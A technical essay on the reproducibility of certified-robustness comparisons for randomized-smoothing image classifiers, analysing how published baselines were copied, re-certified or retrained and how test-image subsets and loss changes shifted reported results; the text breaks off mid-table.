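# Reproducibility of certified-robustness comparisons that reuse released smoothed classifiers

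## How a smoothed classifier is certified

A classifier is certifiably robust at an image when someone can prove that no change to the image below a stated size will alter the classifier's answer. Ordinary neural networks come without such proofs, and an attacker can usually make them misclassify an image with a change too small for people to see. Randomized smoothing can provide this proof for networks of any size. It runs a network on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the most frequent answer. When that answer has a wider lead over the others, the proof covers larger changes to the image.

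Since 2019, researchers have published a series of methods for training the underlying network so that the proofs hold for larger perturbations. Each new method has to outperform the older ones in a table, and researchers often compute the older results from checkpoints, files of trained weights that the older methods' inventors released online. How reliable such a table is depends on what a checkpoint determines and what the person certifying it still has to choose.

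### The guarantee

Call the ordinary network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, returns for an image x the class that f most often gives to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise: a separate random draw for every pixel value, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. This σ is the noise level. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee on which the later training papers rely. If f gives class A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and p_A is above one half, then g answers A for every image within the distance

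R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

of x. R is the certified radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The distance is the l2 distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. On the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 leaves room to change one pixel by all 255 of its brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

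The proof is a worst-case argument. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts its cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much f's answers can change. Among all classifiers that return A on a share p_A of the old cloud, the one that returns A least often on the new cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the side the attacker is moving away from. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in the theory of statistical tests. For that classifier, the share of A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

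This argument does not depend on how f works or how it was trained, so anyone can download a network and certify it without help from its makers. R is the best possible radius for someone who knows only p_A, but a particular smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond it. Cohen and colleagues construct a case where g gives the same answer everywhere, yet the formula certifies only an arbitrarily small radius. A table of certified radii therefore ranks classifiers by how much robustness this argument can prove.

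The theorem has a longer form that also uses p_B, an upper bound on the runner-up class's share of the votes: R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Setting p_B to 1 − p_A gives the short form. Cohen and colleagues preferred the short form because, in their experience, most votes that do not go to the top class go to one other class. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short form does worse when those votes are spread over several classes. With a top class at 45% and a runner-up at 20%, the long form certifies a radius of about 0.36σ, while the short form certifies nothing because p_A is below one half. Votes are more often spread out like this at high noise levels.

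### The CERTIFY procedure

Nobody can calculate the true share of class A for a deep network, so one has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY, and their settings have become the usual ones. For each test image:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies, run f on them, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Draw n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to the candidate.
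3. Turn the count into a lower bound p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p_A is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

The two rounds of sampling need separate noise. If the same votes were used to pick the top class and to estimate its share, a class could win by luck, and that luck would also inflate its bound. The first round can be small because one class usually dominates and a wrong guess does little harm. The wrong class will rarely get half of the 100,000 votes in the second round, so the procedure will usually abstain.

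The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the lowest true share at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability α. Suppose the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes at σ = 0.50. The raw share is 0.990 and the bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is about 1.15. The raw share would give 1.16, so using the bound reduces the radius only slightly at this sample size. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the raw share is the same, but the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99. Papers call n the certification budget. Certification is slow at n = 100,000 because the network must run 100,000 times per image.

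Sampling noise is small when the network is confident. A second run of CERTIFY on the image with 99,000 votes would typically shift the radius by about 0.005. The noise matters more near the abstention threshold, because CERTIFY abstains unless the candidate class gets roughly 50,500 of the 100,000 votes.

The failure probability α applies to each image separately. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for this but left it out of their tables because they considered it negligible. By their formula, the correction lowers a certified accuracy of 42% on all 10,000 images by only about 0.2 percentage points, at 99.9% confidence in the overall figure.

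### The ceiling on the radius

Even a perfect score does not buy an unlimited radius. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the true share p could still be slightly below 1, because a share of p produces n straight votes with probability pⁿ. The bound is the p at which that probability equals α, which is α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is therefore

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

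At α = 0.001 this comes to about 3.8σ for n = 100,000 and 3.2σ for n = 10,000. More sampling helps slowly: a million copies per image would raise the ceiling to about 4.35σ. (Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 samples as the price of certifying 4σ. That is a round figure, and the formula asks for about 218,000.)

In nearly every plot in this literature, the share of images certified at a given radius falls gently as the radius grows, then drops straight to zero because of the ceiling. The results of Cohen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, in per cent of test images, show where this drop occurs. The last column is calculated from the formula.

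| σ | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3.81 |

At σ = 0.25, a quarter of the images are certified at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00. No vote count at that σ and n could have produced a radius of 1.00, so a zero above the maximum certifiable radius provides no information about the training method.

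### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

The entries in that table are certified accuracies. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with a radius of at least r. An abstention counts as a failure, and so does a wrong class, whatever its radius. At r = 0, the certified accuracy is the accuracy of the smoothed classifier on unaltered images.

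Two classifiers often have curves that cross, one ahead at small radii and the other at large ones. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, therefore also reported a single number, the average certified radius or ACR:

ACR = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ · 1[the answer on image i is correct],

where N is the number of test images, Rᵢ is the radius that CERTIFY returns for image i, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong or withheld one. Take four images: two correct with radii 1.2 and 0.6, one wrong with radius 0.9, one abstention. The certified accuracy is 50% at r = 0.5 and 25% at r = 1.0, and the ACR is 1.8/4 = 0.45.

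The average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, which gives readers a rough check on published tables. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, list certified accuracies at radii in steps of 0.25 for a CIFAR-10 network trained with noise at σ = 0.50. Joining those points with straight lines gives an area of 0.528, close to the reported ACR of 0.525. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, object that ACR is overly sensitive to gains on easy images and depends strongly on the certification budget.

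### Four ways to train the base classifier

The guarantee holds for any network but is of little use for most, because a network trained only on clean photographs does not reliably recognise them under heavy noise. In that case, p_A is low or the top class is wrong. Training the network to handle noise raises p_A.

The simplest remedy is to add the noise during training too. Gaussian training, the method of Cohen and colleagues, adds fresh noise of standard deviation σ to every training image and minimises the standard cross-entropy loss for the correct label.

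SmoothAdv is adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) average the network's class probabilities over one to eight noisy copies of a training image, then use a few gradient steps to search for a nearby image where the correct class has the lowest average probability. The network trains on noisy copies of that image. The certificate still comes from running CERTIFY after training, not from the attack. The user must choose σ, the maximum size of the attack, the number of gradient steps and the number of noisy copies.

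MACER trains without the attack and includes the certified radius in the loss. Vote counts change in jumps and give no usable gradient, so Zhai and colleagues compute a radius from class probabilities averaged over noisy copies of each image (16 on CIFAR-10). Images that the network classifies correctly incur a penalty that grows as this radius falls further below a cap. Without the cap, the very steep slope of Φ⁻¹ near 1 would destabilize training. They set the cap at 4σ, just above the largest radius CERTIFY can return with 100,000 samples.

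Consistency regularization is based on the observation that a network with constant output under noise has a p_A of 1. Jeong and Shin add a loss term that penalises the distance between the prediction on each noisy copy of an image and the mean prediction over the copies. Two copies per image are enough, and one weight, λ, sets the strength of the term. One can add the term to Gaussian training or to SmoothAdv, so a result reported for consistency regularization also depends on the base training method.

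### What a checkpoint fixes

A checkpoint holds the weights of one base classifier. The weights only work in the architecture they came from. In the papers on these four methods, that is mostly a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each checkpoint is intended for the noise level σ used in its training. The person who runs CERTIFY determines everything else about the published number. The public certification code takes the noise level, n, α and the spacing between test images as settings separate from the checkpoint.

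The theorem holds for any f and any σ, so the noise level at test time is a free choice. Someone can certify a checkpoint trained at σ = 0.25 with σ = 0.50 and still obtain valid radii. But the noise is then twice as strong as in training, which will usually lower the correct class's vote share. Salman and colleagues certify at the training σ unless they state otherwise, and Jeong and Shin do so for every model in their main comparisons.

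Evaluators can also choose which images to certify. Cohen and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 images from ImageNet. They found that α has little effect on certified accuracy. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the largest certifiable radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.9σ.

The number of noise samples, n, can greatly affect certified accuracy at large radii. With n = 100,000, the best SmoothAdv checkpoint that Jeong and Shin certified at σ = 0.50 reached 24.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 1.75. With n = 10,000, the largest radius that can be certified at that σ is 1.60, so the same checkpoint would score zero at 1.75.

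## Copying, re-certifying or retraining a baseline

Researchers comparing a new training method with an older one can get the older method's results in three ways. They can copy the numbers from the older paper. They can re-certify, which means downloading the older method's checkpoint and running CERTIFY on it again. Or they can retrain, which means training a network with the older method and then certifying it.

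A copied result keeps the older paper's test images, number of noisy copies, noise level, and choice of which trained network to report. If the new paper makes any of these choices differently, its table compares more than training methods. Copying also limits the comparison to the metrics and radii that the older paper printed.

Re-certifying keeps the weights and lets the researcher test old and new networks under the same conditions. Sampling noise has little effect, because over 10,000 images the small shifts in individual radii average out to well below the third decimal of the ACR. A re-certified result that clearly differs from the published one therefore points to different test images, different settings or a different weight file. But re-certifying does not equalise training, so the old and new networks may still differ in the number of epochs (passes through the training data),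 architecture, training data and tuning effort.

Retraining can equalise those as well, but it produces a new baseline network whose quality depends on how well someone else ran the method. Jeong and Shin count four hyperparameters each for SmoothAdv and MACER. Setting one of them badly weakens the baseline and makes the new method look better, so researchers have little incentive to keep tuning.

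### How two papers mixed the three ways

In the MACER paper, Zhai and colleagues compared their method with Gaussian training and SmoothAdv. They used the checkpoints released for those two methods and reported "their original numbers whenever available". The baseline results therefore include both copied and re-certified numbers, and the tables do not mark which are which. Zhai and colleagues also ran Gaussian training themselves, since MACER reduces to it when it uses one noisy copy per image and no radius penalty.

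They could not have copied the ACR values, because the papers on Gaussian training and SmoothAdv did not report that metric. Someone had to compute them from the checkpoints or from saved certification results. This may explain why the ImageNet ACRs differ from those Jeong and Shin later published for the same two baselines, even though the certified accuracies in the two papers agree to the whole per cent in all 22 non-zero entries they share.

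| ImageNet baseline | Certified accuracy at r = 0, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 (both papers) | ACR, Zhai and colleagues | ACR, Jeong and Shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.50 | 57, 46, 37, 29 | 0.720 | 0.733 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 0.50 | 54, 49, 43, 37 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1.00 | 44, 38, 33, 26 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| SmoothAdv, σ = 1.00 | 40, 37, 34, 30 | 1.003 | 1.040 |

With the same weights, images and settings, the ACRs should match to within about 0.001. Copying the accuracies and computing the ACRs separately would produce this pattern, but neither paper explains it.

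The gap is large enough to change a ranking. At σ = 1.00, Zhai and colleagues report an ACR of 1.008 for MACER and 1.003 for SmoothAdv. Copying the 1.008 into a table beside Jeong and Shin's 1.040 for SmoothAdv would put SmoothAdv ahead. That would be a bad comparison, because whatever raised the SmoothAdv figure might have raised MACER's too. Jeong and Shin left MACER out of their ImageNet table.

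For CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin used official checkpoints "whenever possible". Their results for Gaussian training are a useful check on the approach, because Cohen and colleagues had published the same quantities. Of the 18 non-zero entries that the two papers share at σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00, 17 agree to within half a percentage point. The exception is at σ = 1.00 and radius 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues have 41% and Jeong and Shin 39.2%. All ten entries in that row of Jeong and Shin's table are multiples of 0.2 percentage points. Results on 500 images always are, while results on 10,000 images would have an odd last digit about half the time. The row probably rests on 500 images, although the paper describes its evaluation as covering the full test set. (Jeong and Shin themselves traced a mismatch with the published MACER results to a different choice of test images.)

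Jeong and Shin trained the remaining baselines, including stability training, an older method that penalises differences between the predictions on a clean image and on a noisy copy. Its results show how much a retrained baseline depends on tuning. They tried five strengths of the penalty at each noise level and reported the best. At σ = 0.25, a strength of 2 gave an ACR of 0.421. Strengths of 5, 10 and 20 all gave 0.102, with 10.7% of the images classified correctly, which is about what guessing achieves with ten classes. If they had tried only these larger values, the table would have made stability training look ineffective.

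They also retrained every baseline on MNIST. For MACER they started from the published hyperparameters, but at σ = 1.00 they had to lower the weight of the radius penalty from 16 to 6 before training succeeded. They checked that the resulting ACRs were comparable to the published ones. This check requires published figures, so even a paper that retrains everything benefits from the older results.

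### What each way costs

Re-certifying or retraining a baseline takes GPU time, while copying takes none. Published estimates of that time differ. Zhai and colleagues trained on an NVIDIA P100, while Jeong and Shin used a TITAN X; both cards date from 2016. The table gives the hours for one CIFAR-10 network on one card.

| Training method | Zhai and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | Jeong and Shin, σ = 0.50 |
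|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Gaussian with consistency regularization | – | 8.7 |
| MACER | 61.6 | 14.1 |
| SmoothAdv | 82.9 | 23.1 |

The TITAN X took 3.5 times as long as the other card for Gaussian training but was 3.6 times as fast on SmoothAdv, so the SmoothAdv runs must have involved different amounts of work. SmoothAdv's training time grows with the number of attack steps and noisy copies. Jeong and Shin timed it with ten steps and two copies, but Zhai and colleagues do not give the configuration they timed. SmoothAdv takes either 5 or 63 times as long as Gaussian training, depending on the paper.

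Zhai and colleagues trained their ImageNet models on four P100 GPUs. Gaussian training took 54 hours, MACER 118 and SmoothAdv 193. The SmoothAdv run took about eight days, or 772 GPU-hours, for one network at one noise level.

Memory can be an obstacle too. In Jeong and Shin's measurements, MACER needed 9.4 GB at its peak and SmoothAdv 3.0 GB.

These timing tables combine training times from new runs with ACRs from released networks. Zhai and colleagues list 82.9 hours, measured on their own machine, beside an ACR of 0.538. The same ACR appears in their main table, where the baselines are checkpoints released by the baselines' creators. Jeong and Shin's timing table likewise repeats the ACRs of the released SmoothAdv and MACER networks to three decimals. A new training run would rarely reproduce an ACR that closely. If the timed run used different settings from the released network, the hours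 and the ACR in a row belong to two different networks.

Re-certified and retrained baselines both need certification, which is slow. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on an RTX 2080 Ti, a card from 2018. At that speed, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours, and 500 ImageNet images take about 15 hours. The full ImageNet validation set of 50,000 images would take 64 days, so papers certify a sample of it.

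Reuse saves much more time for some methods than for others. Certifying a CIFAR-10 network on the full test set takes roughly ten to thirty times as long as Gaussian training, so a researcher who is going to certify anyway could retrain that baseline with little extra compute. SmoothAdv training on CIFAR-10 takes between half and twice as long as certification. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv training takes more than a week on four cards, compared with 15 hours for certification. Certification is also easier to speed up because the images are independent. Ten cards finish in a tenth of the time, and 500 CIFAR-10 images need only about two hours on one card.

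These comparisons are rough because they mix GPUs of different speeds. Newer hardware shortens all of these times, but the ratio of training time to certification time should change less than the times themselves, because both tasks consist mainly of running the network on noisy images.

Reusing released checkpoints saves the most time on tuning. Salman and colleagues trained hundreds of SmoothAdv networks to find good settings. At Jeong and Shin's figure of 23 hours per network, training every hundred would take one GPU about 96 days. A small research group that downloads the best of these checkpoints benefits from a search it could hardly repeat itself.

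### Published numbers that change between versions

A copied baseline can depend on which version of the paper it comes from, because a paper often exists in several versions with different results. Salman and colleagues list the certified accuracy of their best ImageNet classifiers at each radius. At radius 1.0, the figure is 43% in their June 2019 preprint and 45% in the conference proceedings. Because the table takes the best classifier at each radius, adding one better network between the versions would be enough to raise the figure.

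Jeong and Shin certified one released SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.50 and got 43% at this radius, two points below the 45% in the proceedings. Their own network, trained with consistency regularization at the same noise level, got 44%, which is ahead of the re-certified baseline but behind the published figure. Each one-point gap is about five of the 500 images, so neither ordering deserves much confidence.

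Jeong and Shin's paper on consistency regularization changed more between versions. In an earlier preprint, they report an ACR of 0.727 for CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.00 and λ = 10, where λ is the weight of the consistency term. In the supplement to the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they report 0.756 for what looks like the same setting. They don't explain the difference in either text, but the loss functions are a likely reason for it.

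In the preprint, the extra loss is λ times the cross-entropy between the mean prediction over the noisy copies and each single prediction. Cross-entropy is the sum of two quantities:

cross-entropy = KL + H.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a single prediction lies from the mean prediction. H is the entropy of the mean prediction, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The preprint therefore penalises both with the same weight:

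preprint: λ·KL + λ·H.

In the conference version, Jeong and Shin gave the entropy a weight of its own, η, and set it to 0.5 in most experiments:

conference version: λ·KL + 0.5·H.

With λ = 10, the weight on the entropy fell from 10 to 0.5, so the label "λ = 10" refers to two different training methods. The ACRs from the two versions show that the effect of this change depends on the dataset, the noise level and λ.

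| Data and setting | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, λ = 20 | 0.551 | 0.552 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50, λ = 10 | 0.725 | 0.720 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00, λ = 10 | 0.727 | 0.756 |
| MNIST, σ = 1.00, λ = 10 | 1.743 | 1.735 |
| MNIST, σ = 1.00, λ = 25 | 1.737 | 1.226 |

Some of the small differences may be chance variation between training runs, but the difference in the last row is too large for that. At λ = 25, the preprint's network classifies 90.5% of the unaltered digits correctly, and the later network classifies 73.2% correctly. This matters for retraining as much as for copying, because anyone who uses the preprint's λ with the later loss may get a much worse baseline than either version of the paper reports.

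The change also affected a comparison with SmoothAdv. At σ = 0.50, the best released SmoothAdv network has an ACR of 0.717. In the preprint, adding consistency regularization to SmoothAdv gives 0.716, so it does not help. The conference version reports 0.726, using the new loss and a different λ. The headline result, at σ = 1.00, rose from 0.799 to 0.816, while the baseline rows stayed the same, at 0.785 for the best SmoothAdv network and 0.744 for MACER.

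### What a release contains

Re-certifying a baseline depends on what its authors released and whether it is still online. The repository for Gaussian training contains code and trained models, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The repository was last updated in May 2019 and was online when Ecosyste.ms checked it in March 2025. The SmoothAdv repository was last updated in November 2019 and was online when checked in July 2025.

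The weights may be unavailable even when the repository is online. The repository for Gaussian training is only 7.2 MB, but the weights of a single 50-layer ImageNet network take up about 100 MB, so the trained models must be stored elsewhere, behind a download link. That link can stop working while the code remains online.

The index lists the SmoothAdv repository under an MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the code. It lists a readme file but no licence for the Gaussian training repository.

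The best evidence that MACER released its weights is that Jeong and Shin evaluated them in 2020 and linked to the repository. Jeong's GitHub profile describes the consistency regularization repository only as code for the paper. If the repository has no weights, anyone who wants to use the method as a baseline has to copy the reported results or retrain the model.

Releases can also be partial. Jeong and co-authors later developed another training method, SmoothMix, and its GitHub page links to only the ImageNet networks, on Google Drive. Those networks take the most computation to retrain, so even a partial release saves later researchers most of the work.

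Some releases include certification logs, which record the certified radius for each test image and whether the prediction was correct. From these, anyone can compute the ACR, the certified accuracy at a radius the paper left out, or the result on a subset of the images, in seconds and without a GPU. One GitHub repository, for a method that puts a denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, contains the logs and a script that generates all the paper's tables from them. With logs, a later reader could have traced the ACR discrepancies on ImageNet to individual images.

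A log can show settings that a copied figure omits, though it cannot replace the weights when the new comparison needs another noise level or more noisy copies. In the denoising release, a folder name for one set of CIFAR-10 results includes "N10000" and σ = 0.25, which suggests 10,000 noisy copies per image. With that many copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.80, compared with 0.95 for 100,000 copies. Reusing those results in a table of networks certified with 100,000 copies would put the older method at a disadvantage at large radii.

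## Same weights, different test images

Re-certifying a released network does not always reproduce its published result. Jeong and Shin re-certified the three MACER networks released for CIFAR-10 and got a lower ACR for each than Zhai and colleagues had published. The drop was large enough to change the ranking.

| σ | MACER, Zhai and colleagues | SmoothAdv, Zhai and colleagues | MACER, Jeong and Shin | SmoothAdv, Jeong and Shin |
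|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.556 | 0.538 | 0.531 | 0.544 |
| 0.50 | 0.726 | 0.709 | 0.691 | 0.717 |
| 1.00 | 0.792 | 0.787 | 0.744 | 0.785 |

MACER is ahead of SmoothAdv at every noise level in the older paper and behind it at every noise level in the newer one.

Jeong and Shin explain the drop in a footnote. They found that the official MACER code certifies 500 consecutive images from the test file by default, whereas they certified all 10,000. Zhai and colleagues describe their figures as test-set results and don't mention a subset.

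The reversal does not depend on the small changes in the SmoothAdv column. Comparing MACER's full-test-set figures with SmoothAdv's older ones, MACER still scores lower at all three noise levels: 0.531 against 0.538, 0.691 against 0.709, and 0.744 against 0.787.

Re-certification reversed some comparisons but not all. On the full test set at σ = 0.50, MACER still has the higher certified accuracy at radii up to 0.75, with 64.2% against 53.1% on unaltered images. SmoothAdv has the higher certified accuracy from radius 1.00. At σ = 1.00, Zhai and colleagues reported the two methods within one percentage point of each other at all ten radii, but SmoothAdv leads at all ten after re-certification.

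### Which images the SmoothAdv figures rest on

Testing on a subset of images distorts a comparison less if both methods are tested on the same subset. So it matters whether Zhai and colleagues certified SmoothAdv on the same 500 images as MACER, and whether both papers used the same SmoothAdv networks.

At two of the three noise levels, σ = 0.50 and 1.00, both papers list a SmoothAdv network trained with ten attack steps, two noisy copies per image and a maximum attack size of 2.0, so the files are very probably the same. At σ = 0.25, Zhai and colleagues used a network trained with eight noisy copies, while Jeong and Shin used one trained with four. The rise from 0.538 to 0.544 there may therefore come from the network, the images or both.

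The older SmoothAdv figures almost certainly do not come from the full test set. At σ = 0.50, Zhai and colleagues give 50% certified accuracy at radius 0, and Jeong and Shin get 53.1% from a network with the same settings. Two runs over the same 10,000 images would not differ by three points. The figures at σ = 1.00 also conflict: Salman and colleagues report 18% and 16% at radii 2.00 and 2.25 for the best of the networks they trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but the MACER paper gives 19% and 17% for one of those networks.

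Zhai and colleagues probably copied the Gaussian-training baseline accuracies in the MACER paper from the appendix by Salman and colleagues, which lists certified accuracies for the networks of Cohen and colleagues beside their own. At σ = 0.25 and 0.50, 12 non-zero entries in that appendix have counterparts in the MACER paper. Nine are identical and the other three differ by one point. By contrast, only one of the 11 entries that Cohen and colleagues published for the full test set at those noise levels matches the MACER paper exactly. Copying from the appendix would also be in line with Zhai and colleagues' policy of using original numbers where they could.

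The appendix seems to report results on 500 images, although Salman and colleagues write in a footnote that they certified the full CIFAR-10 test set. Its row for Gaussian training at σ = 1.00 matches, after rounding, the row in Jeong and Shin's table whose entries are all multiples of 0.2 points, as expected when each of 500 images counts for 0.2 points.

The accuracies at σ = 0.50 make it doubtful that these were the same 500 images that the MACER code uses. On the full test set, MACER's accuracy at radii 0 and 0.25 is 1.8 and 2.5 points lower, while SmoothAdv's is 3.1 and 3.2 points higher. A subset that is easy for one network is usually easy for another. If the two networks disagree on a fifth of the images, shifts this large in opposite directions would be two to three standard errors from the result expected with a shared subset. The older table therefore probably compares MACER on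 one set of 500 images with SmoothAdv on another.

Jeong and Shin's own table has a milder form of the same problem. Besides the best SmoothAdv networks, they list SmoothAdv at one fixed setting, with ACRs of 0.689 at σ = 0.50 and 0.682 at σ = 1.00. All 18 non-zero accuracies in those two rows are multiples of 0.2, which would happen by chance about once in 260,000 tables, so these rows were probably also computed on 500 images. The rows for MACER and the best SmoothAdv networks contain odd last digits, so the reversal does not have this weakness.

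### How far 500 images can be off

The standard error of a certified accuracy p measured on N randomly chosen images is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

| Certified accuracy | Standard error, 500 images | Standard error, 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 1.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 5% | 1.0 points | 0.2 points |

A result of 50% on 500 images is therefore compatible with anything from about 46% to 54% on a much larger set. (The errors for 10,000 images matter to someone who wants to know how a network would do on new photographs. If the question is only how it does on the CIFAR-10 test set, certifying all 10,000 images leaves no such error.)

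The ACR needs one more step, because radii vary from image to image by more than a yes-or-no score does. Their spread can be estimated from a published row. If A(r) is the certified accuracy at radius r, the variance of the radius over the test images, counting failures as zero, is

2∫ r·A(r) dr − ACR².

For the MACER networks, this gives standard deviations of about 0.37, 0.69 and 1.1 at the three noise levels. Dividing each by √500 gives the standard error of an ACR measured on 500 images.

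| σ | Standard error of MACER's ACR, 500 images | Fall in MACER's ACR on the full test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| 0.50 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.048 |

The drops are between 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors, so sampling variation with 500 images is enough to explain them. The fact that all three networks dropped is little extra evidence against chance, because they were tested on the same set of images, and a set that is easy at one noise level tends to be easy at the others.

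If MACER and SmoothAdv were tested on different sets of 500 images, sampling error in both ACRs adds to the uncertainty of the difference between them. MACER's published leads in ACR over SmoothAdv were 0.018, 0.017 and 0.005, and their standard errors would be about 0.024, 0.05 and 0.07. Each lead is smaller than its standard error, so the older table could not have shown which method was better by ACR.

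On the full test set, SmoothAdv's leads of 0.013, 0.026 and 0.041 are each about 2.5 standard errors, even on the pessimistic assumption that the two methods' errors are unrelated. This is decent evidence about these particular networks, but a second training run of either method might give a different gap.

The chance selection of test images may not explain the whole difference. Zhai and colleagues varied four MACER settings one at a time at σ = 0.25. The settings they adopted had an ACR of 0.556, while the best alternative in each sweep reached between 0.538 and 0.550. They do not describe a separate set of images for tuning. If they chose the settings using the same 500 test images, part of the adopted settings' lead would come from a better fit to those images and would disappear on the other 9,500. The same could apply to the SmoothAdv baseline, which they picked for its high ACR from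 hundreds of released networks.

### Contiguous and evenly spaced subsets

Cohen and colleagues' certification code lets the user certify every k-th test image. With k = 20, it uses 500 CIFAR-10 images spread across the whole test set. The MACER code uses 500 consecutive images.

For CIFAR-10, the two choices are about equally good as samples. The file mixes the ten classes, so 500 consecutive images and every twentieth image are both close to a random draw, and both have the standard errors given above.

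How test images are selected matters a great deal when the file is sorted by class. PyTorch's standard loader for image folders reads ImageNet class by class, with 50 validation images in each class. The first 500 images would cover only ten of the 1,000 classes, and a network that classifies fish well would get a misleadingly high score. Taking every hundredth image gives one image from each of 500 classes. Even spacing is the safer default because the user doesn't need to know how the file is arranged.

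The problem on CIFAR-10 comes from mixing the two conventions. Any block of 500 consecutive test images contains exactly 25 images from the every-twentieth subset, so two papers can both report "500 test images" even though 95% of their images differ.

### Why the same images give a sharper comparison

Some images are hard for every network. When two networks are tested on the same images, that shared difficulty affects both scores and cancels in the difference. Only images on which the networks' results differ help show which network is better.

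Suppose network A succeeds and B fails on a share b of the images, and the reverse happens on a share c. A's lead is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/N).

If two networks each score about 50% and disagree on 10% of the images, the standard error of the gap between them is 1.4 points when both are tested on the same 500 images and 3.2 points when each is tested on a separate set of 500. Each separate set would need five times as many images to match the precision of the shared set.

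This is why a small subset can still be useful. A researcher who tests both networks on the same 500 images can detect a gap of about three points, even though each score alone is uncertain by more than four. This advantage is lost if one score is copied from a paper that used other images. Using the same images also doesn't make the individual scores more accurate, since an unusually easy subset will inflate both.

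Published tables contain only the totals, but b and c can be computed from per-image certification logs. Salman and colleagues state that their repository includes these logs for all their results, so a researcher who certifies a new network on the same images can count the disagreements without running SmoothAdv again. Readers of the finished paper can do so only if the new method's logs are also public.

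### ImageNet comparisons usually rest on 500 images

Cohen et al., Salman et al., and Jeong and Shin each certify 500 ImageNet images. With that many images, a single score near 40% accuracy again has a standard error of 2.2 points. Many of the gaps between methods in their tables are one or two points.

The ImageNet accuracies for Gaussian training agree to the whole per cent across these papers, so they appear to come from the same images or the same logs. Sharing images makes the papers' rankings more reliable than the standard errors of the individual scores suggest, though a one-point gap is still too small to rank two networks reliably. If two networks disagree on 10% of the images, reducing the standard error of the difference between their scores to half a point would take 4,000 images. At the 110 seconds per image that Cohen and colleagues measured, that is about five days on one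 GPU for each network.

MACER's ImageNet results are harder to judge because Zhai and colleagues do not state which images they used for MACER, and Jeong and Shin's footnote concerns only CIFAR-10. The baseline rows match the usual 500 images. At σ = 0.50, the table gives MACER 64% on unaltered images, ten points above SmoothAdv, which is about three standard errors even if the images differ. If they do differ, MACER's ACR lead at the same noise level, 0.831 against 0.815, would mean very little. If the MACER code's practice of taking neighbouring images carried over to a class-sorted ImageNet folder, even the ten-point gap would be suspect.

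### A Gaussian baseline that sampling error cannot explain

The two papers also disagree about Gaussian training, and the subset does not fully explain the difference. At σ = 1.00, Zhai and colleagues report an ACR of 0.458 and a certified accuracy of 5% at radius 2.00, while Jeong and Shin report 0.542 and 10.0%. MACER's apparent improvement over this baseline depends on which paper is used, with its ACR 73% higher than the baseline in the older paper and 37% higher in the newer one.

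The certified accuracies differ, though all of them should describe the same network, the one that Cohen and colleagues released for σ = 1.00.

| Source | r = 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
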